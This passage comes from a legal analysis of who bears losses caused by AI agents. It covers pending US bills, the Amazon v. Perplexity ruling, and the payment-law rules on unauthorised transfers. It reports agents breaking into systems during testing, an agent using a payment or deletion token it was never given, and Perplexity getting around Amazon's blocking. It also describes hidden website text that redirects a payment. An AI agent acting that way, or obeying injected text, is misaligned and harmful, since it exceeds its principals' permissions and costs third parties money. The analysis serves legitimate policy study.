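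The bill might help companies less than this implies. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general can sue under its provision on lawsuits. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee gives the same list. As written, the bill seems to give Hugging Face and PocketOS no claim of their own, which may be a drafting mistake. Hugging Face would have another problem, because the bill's standard for defects applies at the time of "sale or distribution" and OpenAI was still testing its agents.

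Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. It can also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, so the pottery studio could owe the violin dealer Ruth Adler its bankrupt agent builder's $360,000 share. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the court must dismiss the claim against a deployer that has neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. Carelessness alone is not a ground for deployer liability under the Act, so Adler's complaint that the studio left a faulty kiln unattended would have to rest on state law.

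The bill does not mention tool operators, but its broad definition of an AI system includes software that facilitates actions by "static" computational methods. Read literally, this could cover Railway's API, which would make Railway the developer of a covered product. A court would probably resist that reading, since the bill's stated subject is advanced AI products.

Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy fits the intrusion more closely. It would amend the CFAA to make developers and deployers civilly and criminally liable, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. In the bill, "operator" means a deployer, not a tool operator. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, since it was testing them for that ability. The dispute would be over whether its containment was a reasonable safeguard.

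Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as covering "reckless design" and "reckless deployment". The developer standard that 葉 reports is lower, because a company that should have known about a risk may have been negligent rather than reckless. Negligence is a sensible basis for compensation but a harsh one for criminal punishment, particularly as Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences.

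Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face would then no longer need to prove that OpenAI's containment was careless, and other tool operators could benefit in the same way when a stranger's agent damages their systems.

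The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is much narrower. This model bill from an AI safety advocacy group treats the development of frontier models as an ultra-hazardous activity, but only if a model causes one of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
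- at least $1 billion in property damage

It applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Deployers, infrastructure providers, "tooling providers" and end users are exempt. A developer could not use a contract to make others cover its liability. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of them.

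The Hugging Face intrusion was almost certainly too small to meet the thresholds. These can also apply to total harm over 12 months, so smaller accidents could add up. But reaching $1 billion would take about 16,700 losses of $60,000, the figure assumed earlier for PocketOS, and lost data and disrupted business would also have to count as property damage.

A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would matter more for ordinary accidents. It would classify frontier models as products under state law and authorise joint and several liability along the value chain. A tool operator could face claims if a court considered the operator part of that chain.

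### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability instead of new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability laws to new rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees and warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

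The Hugging Face intrusion is not the best example of Weil's gap, because the claim that OpenAI was negligent looks fairly strong. A clearer example would be a mail-order firm that uses a well-tested agent to compare shipping prices. The agent breaks into a freight company's private price database, and the freight company spends $40,000 investigating. Suppose the developer and the firm both took reasonable care:

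- A negligence claim fails because nobody was careless.
- A hacking claim fails because no person intended or knew about the intrusion.
- Strict liability for dangerous activities fails because there was no physical harm.
- Treating the agent like an employee fails because, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* stresses, an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and software cannot commit one.

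The freight company would therefore bear its own loss. If a human employee had broken into the database to do the same job, the freight company could have sued the employee and perhaps the employer.

Bessent's principle would make the developer pay in this case, but existing law would not. The CLAIM Act might make the developer pay if its final text covers financial loss. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not make the developer liable, because it had reasonable safeguards, and the AI LEAD Act does not seem to let a company sue. The loss is far too small for the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill to apply.

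Federal policy is also somewhat inconsistent on this point. A federal framework described by The Fulcrum would protect developers from liability when third parties misuse their tools, and warns Congress against open-ended liability. That protection is compatible with Bessent's principle when the misuse is deliberate, but harder to reconcile with it if developers can call any unwise instruction misuse, including a request to get into a full fitness class.

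Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, takes a position between Bessent's and Weil's. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to apply to new situations, and that state tort law and the FTC's powers could support civil cases. But he recognised that intent requirements limit criminal law, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The common law is flexible enough to cover many accidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Courts would have to change it much more to help the freight company, and that might take years.

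### Does liability discourage testing?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, objects that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. A developer that finds a problem creates a record that a victim's lawyers can use to show it knew, while one that never looked can at least argue that it did not expect the harm.

Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a test that reveals a model's hacking skills would be direct evidence that the developer knew about them. The Hugging Face case adds another problem, because the test itself caused the harm. A developer that fears liability claims could improve its containment, but it could also run fewer tests.

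Negligence law partly addresses this problem because it also covers risks that a developer should have discovered, so failing to test can itself be careless. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But if nobody ran a test, a victim may struggle to prove what it would have revealed, so a developer could still benefit from not testing.

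Strict liability reduces a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of risks. If it must pay for harm whether or not it knew of the risk, finding the risk early gives it a chance to avoid the cost. Its records could still be used against it, for example to support punitive damages if it found a serious risk and released the model anyway. That seems acceptable, because the developer could avoid those damages by fixing the problem or delaying the release.

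Another approach is to reward openness. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to give companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This could reveal more risks, but it would leave victims to bear the losses from accidents that the audits missed. A narrower protection would let companies keep certain test reports out of court while remaining liable for the harm. Many US states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors in a similar way.

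Lawmakers could also require the tests. At the same Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. Developers could then no longer avoid learning about a model's risks by not testing it. They could still design easy tests, although outside evaluators would make that harder.

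## Amazon v. Perplexity and who may admit an agent

Hugging Face had not invited OpenAI's agents. It is harder to say who is in the wrong when a customer sends an agent into their online account and the website's operator orders the agent out. Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity have been litigating such a case in federal court in California since November 2025.

### What Comet did on Amazon

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A shopper who has logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Comet then requests the next page from Amazon, just as it would if the shopper had clicked. Perplexity is therefore the agent builder, the shopper is the deployer, and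 Amazon is in the position of a tool operator, although Comet uses Amazon's ordinary website and not an API.

Amazon had objected to Perplexity's shopping agents before Comet came out. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had earlier managed Amazon accounts itself, which could make it hard for customers to return goods. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop but later reversed its position. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity got around it within 24 hours.

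Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use this string to disclose when the Assistant was active. Disclosure would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's computer-crime law and asked for an injunction to keep the agent out. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and, according to Mondaq, argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Both complaints have some force, since Perplexity did not disclose its agent to a company that had told it to stay out,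 and Amazon had launched AI agents of its own in 2025.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, though she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the shoppers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a central question was whether the shoppers' consent was enough. The losses Chesney cited came from the many hours Amazon's staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet, not from bad purchases, and were well over the CFAA's $5,000 minimum.

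Perplexity appealed, arguing that its agent did nothing different from a person using a browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). Three weeks later, Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction and then overturned it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on AI agents under the CFAA. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, considered only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company,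 so the Assistant itself could not have broken the law. Access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The shopper entered Amazon's system, using the Assistant as a tool. The California claim failed for the same reason.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and on Amazon's reading, shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity get in. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy, who had called Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort", felt vindicated in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

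The reasoning is convincing about shoppers but less so about Perplexity, whose servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the site. If Perplexity's employees had guided each shopper's mouse remotely, most people would say the employees had been inside the account. Smith limited the ruling to the evidence before the court and left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers.

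Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the accusation concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, it could supply the new facts Amazon needs. By then the case was back before the district court, with no injunction and no final judgment.

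### When the customer agrees and the platform objects

The appeals court did not decide whether a shopper's consent can authorise an agent after Amazon has refused. The leading precedent is still *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks together. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting friends and, with their permission, sent messages through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

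The court held that Power could reasonably have relied on its users' permission at first, but not after Facebook's letter. Facebook needed the letter because breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then enters the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend agreed to the visit. Power eventually had to pay Facebook about $80,000.

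Amazon argued that it had revoked permission as clearly as Facebook had, and that Power had also only done what its users asked. Perplexity answered that none of its own computers had accessed Amazon's. It pointed instead to *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court found no CFAA violation where a browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to the user. Smith thought neither case was a perfect match.

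| Case | What the software did | Who entered the platform's computers | Result under the CFAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to go out through Facebook | Power, though the court assumed this without discussion | Liable for continuing after the letter |
| *BrandTotal* (2022) | Recorded data the user had received | The user | Not liable for this recording |
| *Perplexity* (2026) | Read pages and took the next step | The user | Violation unlikely on the evidence so far |

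Under these rulings, much depends on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved Comet to the cloud and its own servers logged in to Amazon with the shopper's password, Perplexity would look much more like Power, and Amazon's objection would probably override the shopper's consent. Many agents that call APIs already run on the builder's servers. Server location may be a workable test for hacking, but it would be a strange way to decide who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

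Calling the Assistant the shopper's tool does not answer that question either. A car is its driver's tool, but the manufacturer is still liable for defective brakes. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

The ruling does not prevent platforms from objecting to agents through their contracts. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* had argued that the CFAA was the wrong law for enforcing contractual obligations. In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and telling customers in a popup that an unauthorised agent's continued access violates the Conditions of Use they have accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps and thinks they should respect a business's decision not to take part. But the terms bind Amazon's customers, so to win a contract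 claim against an agent builder, Amazon would have to show that the builder had accepted them too. Otherwise, it might allege that the builder induced customers to break them.

### Does admitting agents make a platform liable?

The lawsuit does not settle whether a platform is liable for the agents it lets in. Amazon is the claimant, and nobody before the appeals court was seeking compensation from Amazon for Comet's mistakes. Amazon's arguments could still help a future victim who sued Amazon.

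Amazon claims the right to choose which agents enter its store, and it employs people to detect and block them. It also knows of the dangers, having warned in its evidence that the Assistant might not select the best price or delivery method and could create security risks. A victim could argue that by admitting an agent, Amazon accepts those risks in exchange for the profit on the agent's orders. If Amazon notices an agent and does nothing, the victim could argue that it tolerated a danger it could have removed.

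The trouble with this argument is that a right to exclude someone does not imply a duty to do so. A café owner can turn away almost anyone but is not responsible for everything the remaining customers do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had known the group was using their services and had not done enough to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding the attack. The claim arose under an anti-terrorism law, so the ruling does not settle what negligence law requires, but a platform would cite it.

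Knowing that agents use a platform is also a weak basis for holding the platform liable. Amazon may know that thousands of agents shop in its store without knowing which of them will misread a request. If an agent does not identify itself, Amazon may not know that it is there. A rule that made platforms liable for every agent they knew about would reward platforms that avoided detecting agents. It would also give Amazon an excuse to exclude its competitors' agents and keep its own.

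The case for making a platform pay is stronger when it knows about a particular fault. Suppose a shopping agent keeps misreading "pack of 12" on a shop's website and ordering 12 packs. After 300 complaints, the shop knows which agent is responsible and could ask buyers to confirm unusually large orders. If it keeps accepting the orders and charging for returns, there is a good case for making it pay because it ignored a known fault, not because it admitted the agent. Whether it would owe a duty in negligence is a separate question.

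### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would take away much of the largest platforms' freedom to exclude agents. He released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee as S. 5051.

As Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, drafted it in June, the bill covers consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Amazon would qualify, but Railway is far too small. The draft has these main rules:

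- Users can authorise an agent to shop, manage what they post or change account settings for them. The authority must be limited in scope, and users must have an easy way to revoke it. The agent gets no more access than its user has.
- Agent providers must register with the FTC, which can set narrower limits on agents' authority in particular commercial settings. It can also deregister providers that break the rules.
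- Providers must take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents act with ordinary care, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep records in real time. An agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. No contract can waive these duties.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, must identify or develop technical standards for limited and revocable credentials, verification of agents' identities, immediate revocation and auditable records.

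The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill would give agents a separate "door" and does not address agents that control the user's browser. Perplexity would then have to enter openly as a registered provider, and Amazon could no longer refuse it at will.

A platform could still refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, whose user had withdrawn consent, or which repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's privacy and security standards, but it would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal. An agent that merely makes mistakes seems to fit none of these grounds. The shop with the 12-pack problem could complain to the FTC but might have to keep admitting the agent in the meantime.

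### The cost of an authorised mistake

Suppose Carla Reyes asks her registered agent to reorder four bags of dog food at $50 each from a large marketplace, and the agent orders 40. The seller doesn't accept returns of pet food, so Reyes has spent $1,800 more than she intended. *AI AGENT Act*, from Senator Warner's office, says one purpose of the bill is to make clear to websites that an agent has valid authorisation. Reyes's agent had valid authorisation, but its credential proved only that she had let it buy things for her, not that she wanted 40 bags.

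The bill does not determine who bears this loss. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user. Most states already have laws that recognise contracts made by software without human review, so the seller would have a decent argument that Reyes must pay.

The draft leaves enforcement to the FTC and gives Reyes no express right to sue her agent's provider for the agent's lack of care. For enforcement and deregistration, it attributes agents' violations to their provider when there is "a pattern or practice" of them, and one order for dog food is not a pattern. Reyes could still sue under state law, because the draft overrides only inconsistent state laws. She could cite the draft's duty of care as evidence of what a reasonable provider would do.

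The drafters were aware of such errors and included a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task is limited to preventing harm to businesses and the government. It does not cover compensation or harm to consumers like Reyes.

The records the bill requires would help Reyes, since they should show an instruction for four bags and an order for 40. Other mistakes would be harder to prove. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, warns in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that reliable records of why an agent acted are not yet available. If the agent had bought an expensive brand, that might be because it misjudged what Reyes liked or because it favoured a product its provider wanted to sell. Goodman expects these explanations to be difficult to tell apart.

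### Should platforms pay for agents they must admit?

A platform that cannot refuse an agent can reasonably object to paying for the agent's mistakes, because it did not choose the agent, which may even compete with its own. The draft bill gives the FTC or a certification body up to 180 days to evaluate a registration and does not clearly keep the agent out in the meantime. Liability is supposed to encourage precautions, but the bill would restrict the most obvious one, keeping careless agents out.

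The law has combined a duty to serve everyone with strict liability before. For centuries, common carriers such as railways had to accept almost anyone's goods and were liable for loss or damage even if they had not been careless. But they could charge for the risk, and they were not liable for damage caused by the sender's bad packing.

A fair rule for platforms could likewise depend on whose error it was. If Reyes had set a limit of $300 per order and the marketplace received that limit but accepted a $2,000 order anyway, the marketplace should pay. It should also pay if it accepted an order after she had revoked the agent's authority, or if its interface turned a 4 into a 40. If it received a valid order for 40 bags with no limit attached, the agent's provider should pay, because the provider could have tested the agent or made it ask Reyes about such an unusual quantity.

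Platforms would find it harder to charge for the risk under the draft than railways did. They could charge agent providers fees in proportion to cost, complexity and risk, but apparently only for use above reasonable thresholds. If one agent order in 20,000 left a platform with a $400 loss, the average loss would be 2 cents per agent order, which any platform could afford. But a platform that could not charge for ordinary use would have to recover the money from all its customers, including those who never use an agent. Requiring agent providers to carry insurance before they register would be fairer. Insurers could charge more for agents that made more mistakes, and Reyes would have a better chance of collecting her $1,800.

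## Payment law, where the operator must verify authority

Banks dealt with unauthorised orders long before AI agents existed. Much like Railway in the PocketOS case, a bank receives an electronic request with a valid credential and carries it out. But US and EU law makes banks bear many of the losses from unauthorised payments, and mostly stops them from contracting out of this liability.

### The US rules for consumers

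The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. Its details are in Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces the regulation with its official interpretations. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank must then restore the money, apart from the consumer's own share:

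- up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or code is lost or stolen
- up to $500 if she tells it later
- without limit for further transfers more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first one, if a timely report would have prevented them

A consumer's carelessness doesn't increase these amounts. Someone who writes her PIN on her debit card still owes only $50 if she reports the theft in time. If she denies having authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that she did. The bank can't charge her even the $50 unless it told her beforehand about her liability and how to report a problem, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*.

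Credit cards come under a separate law, the Truth in Lending Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) reports that a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is usually limited to $50.

### An agent with the consumer's credentials

Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. This exception matters a great deal for agents, and it ends once the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official interpretations, a consumer who lends her card to a relative for groceries is fully liable if the relative buys a television.

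A payment token would probably count as an access device. But the exception refers to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation (as reproduced by Lexaris). Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

Software that isn't a person can't fall under the exception, but this doesn't protect the consumer, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a "person other than the consumer". If the agent is only her tool, she made the payment herself, so the definition does not apply and she bears the loss. If the company running the agent made the payment, it is a person, but she gave it the token, so the exception applies and she still bears the loss.

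Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reaches the same result and calls the matter "largely settled" between users and their banks. The law firm sees more risk in disputes between users and the platforms that make payments for them. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

Some agent platforms might take on a bank's duties. OBA's *Reg E FAQs*, written for bankers, explains that a payment app has its own duties under Regulation E if it issues its own login and has no agreement with the consumer's bank. An agent platform that worked the same way would have to refund users when thieves broke into their agent accounts. It still wouldn't owe a refund when an agent misunderstood the user, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer would be the same.

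### Business accounts

Regulation E does not protect businesses. Their wire transfers and many of their other bank transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all US states have adopted. The main rule is in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-202*. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, an order that passes it binds the customer "whether or not authorized", provided the procedure is commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it followed the procedure, acted in good faith and obeyed any written instruction restricting which orders it may accept.

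In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. Thieves had used a building firm's login details to take about $589,000. The bank's software flagged the payments as very risky, but nobody reviewed them. The bank also asked security questions for practically every payment, which gave software that recorded the firm's keystrokes more chances to capture the answers.

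In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves took $440,000 from a company that had twice declined the bank's offer to require two employees to approve each payment, and the company had to bear the loss. Under Article 4A, as reproduced by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a customer that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by its own choice can't later call that choice unreasonable. This rule could easily apply to the many businesses that will want an agent to pay invoices without a second approval.

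Even a reasonable procedure does not always protect the bank. The customer can escape liability by proving that the thief was neither someone it had entrusted with its payments nor someone who gained access through its systems or from a source it controlled. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, whether the customer was at fault does not matter.

### The European rules

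The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs payments by agents, and Osborne Clarke notes that there is no special regime for them. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. For most online payments, the bank must also apply strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs from different categories, such as a password (something the payer knows) and a fingerprint (something she is). The third category is something she has. The bank must tie the authentication to a specific amount and payee.

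A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. As of early November, the European Parliament had not yet held its second reading. The Regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

The compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the basic structure. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the payer. Otherwise the payer owes at most €50. Unless she acted fraudulently, she owes nothing if she could not have detected the theft of her credentials in time, or if the bank failed to apply strong authentication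 or used an exemption from it. Successful authentication does not necessarily prove that she consented.

Several other rules come close to a statutory duty to enforce permissions:

- Banks must let customers set spending limits and must refuse payments that exceed them.
- If a customer raises a limit remotely, the bank must wait four hours before applying the change, unless she has opted out of the delay.
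- Banks must check payments for signs of fraud before executing them. If the payer's bank can't show that this happened, it has to refund the payment.

The text also lets banks recover losses from payment initiation services, which are companies that start payments from someone else's bank account. The bank refunds the payer first, and the initiation service must compensate the bank if the service was responsible. The service has the burden of proving that nothing went wrong on its side. The bank is not allowed to check for itself whether the payer consented to the service, so the service must do this. The law firm Ashurst asks whether companies that run payment agents need a licence to initiate payments. If they do, EU law would already have a way to pass some losses back to them.

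### One $4,000 payment, three mistakes

Suppose Owen Hale, a homeowner in Ohio, gives his AI agent a token for his bank account and asks it to pay a $4,000 deposit to Marsh Flooring. The payment could go wrong in three ways:

1. **Misreading.** The agent pays Marsh Joinery, which fitted his shelves last year.
2. **Deception.** Hidden text on a website claims that the flooring firm has changed banks. The agent pays the account given there, which belongs to a fraudster.
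3. **Theft.** A thief copies the token from Hale's laptop, and the thief's own agent uses it to send him $4,000.

The table shows whether the payer or the bank bears the loss. The business version assumes Hale paid from a company account with a reasonable security procedure. In the European version, a consumer pays €4,000 under the planned Regulation.

| | US consumer | US business | EU consumer |
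| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading | Hale | The business | The payer, if he approved this payment himself; otherwise unsettled |
| Deception | Probably Hale, but unsettled | The business | Probably the bank, unless the payer approved the new account |
| Theft | The bank, except for $50 or $500 | The business | The bank, except for at most €50, unless the payer was grossly negligent |

**Misreading.** Hale gave the agent the token, so under Regulation E he can't recover from his bank. He can demand the money back from Marsh Joinery, which had no right to it, but that is little use if the joinery is insolvent. A claim against the agent's builder would be subject to the same liability caps and limits on recovering economic loss as PocketOS's claims.

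He would be better off with a credit card. As Goodwin explains, the law lets cardholders dispute purchases that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and the joinery delivered nothing.

A business would also normally bear this loss. Article 4A makes an exception if the bank and the business agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as rejecting payees not on a list. If the business followed the procedure and the bank skipped a step that would have caught the error, the bank bears the loss.

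In Europe, a payer who approved a €4,000 payment to Marsh Joinery on his phone authorised it, even if he meant to pay Marsh Flooring. If the agent paid without asking him, he could argue that he had consented only to a payment to Marsh Flooring. The bank would answer that he had agreed to let the agent act for him. It is unclear which argument would win. If the payment was unauthorised and the bank let it through without strong authentication, the bank must refund the full amount. European banks therefore have a good reason to insist that a human approves each large payment.

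**Deception.** Hale's best argument is that the fraudster made the payment by taking control of the agent. If a criminal had installed malware that sent money from Hale's banking app, the transfer would be unauthorised. But if the criminal had lied to Hale, and Hale had sent the money himself, Regulation E would not normally protect him. A prompt injection resembles both cases. It is closer to malware when the injected text overrides Hale's instructions than when it only gives false information, as it did here. No court seems to have decided whether a payment caused by prompt injection is unauthorised.

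A business would have little chance with that argument. Even if the fraudster took control of its agent, he arguably gained access through the business's own systems, and in that case Article 4A leaves the loss with the business.

The European text is more favourable to the payer. A payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the payer's consent. Here, the fraudster changed where the money went. The bank must also check whether the payee's name matches the account number, and it would owe a refund for failing to warn of a mismatch alone. The payer would find it harder to claim a refund if the bank sent a warning and the agent ignored it. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* adds that online platforms where a fraud started must in some cases reimburse the banks that refunded the victims.

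Britain has gone further by protecting people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers for such transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. There is no guidance yet on agent payments, so Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat some of them like these transfers.

Theft is the simplest case for a US consumer. Hale's bank bears $3,950 if he reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and $3,500 if he takes longer. Keeping the token in an unprotected file doesn't change his liability. For a business, it matters a great deal that the token came from its own laptop, a source it controlled. If the token had leaked from the agent builder's servers instead, the business could argue that the bank should pay. The bank would reply that the business had entrusted the builder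 with its payments.

A European payer probably wouldn't owe even the €50. Copying a token leaves the original in place, so he would have had little chance of noticing the theft. Leaving a token in a readable file might be gross negligence, but if the token alone was enough to move €4,000, the bank failed to apply strong authentication and could not rely on that negligence.

The PocketOS deletion suggests a fourth possibility. Suppose Hale gave his agent a token that could only read his balance, and the agent found his payment token in another file. He had not given anyone the payment token, so the exception in Regulation E would not apply. If the agent counts as his tool, Hale made the payment himself and bears the loss. If the company running the agent made it, the payment was unauthorised and the bank bears most of the loss. The law between users and banks is less settled than Goodwin thinks,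 at least in this case.

### Recording what an agent may buy

Many of these disputes depend on what the user allowed, so payment companies are building systems that record this before payment. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token for a particular agent. The user can set limits on the token, and the card's issuer can see that an agent is paying.

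Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, focuses on evidence. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes two signed records that AP2 uses. The Intent Mandate sets out what the agent may buy and within which limits, for example running shoes for no more than $120. The Cart Mandate fixes the actual goods and price. If anyone changes either record after it is signed, its cryptographic signature no longer matches.

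FBT Gibbons presents these signatures as a defence against prompt injection. If Hale's mandate named Marsh Flooring's account, a payment to any other account would fail the check. The signatures would help much less if the mandate were only "pay the flooring deposit, up to $4,000", because a payment to the fraudster's account would be within those limits and the record would show that Hale had allowed it. The same problem arises if the agent drafts the mandate and the user signs it without reading it.

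In a proposal for the UK, Pinsent Masons would separate whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, such as a £100 budget, from whether each payment stayed within those limits. The company deploying the agent might have to take some responsibility for whether payments stay within the limits. Separating the two questions is more useful than asking whether the agent was "authorised" in general. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) takes the general approach and so arrives at the puzzle of an authorised agent with an unauthorised outcome.

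The card networks' dispute rules do not yet fit agents very well. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card. That bank reclaims the money from the merchant's bank, which usually takes it from the merchant. The merchant normally bears the loss from online fraud, but the issuer bears it if the merchant had the cardholder authenticated through the network's system. Cardholders can also dispute payments over missing or faulty goods and wrong amounts.

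None of these categories covers an agent that orders a real product at the advertised price because it misunderstood the user. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* expects consumers to call such a charge unauthorised while banks and merchants consider it valid. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the division of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform is largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond plain fraud. The agent's builder is normally not a party to a chargeback, which runs between banks and merchants. A signed mandate could prove that the builder's agent made the mistake, but without a rule that makes the builder pay, the merchant or the consumer would still bear the loss.

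### Why the model works for payments

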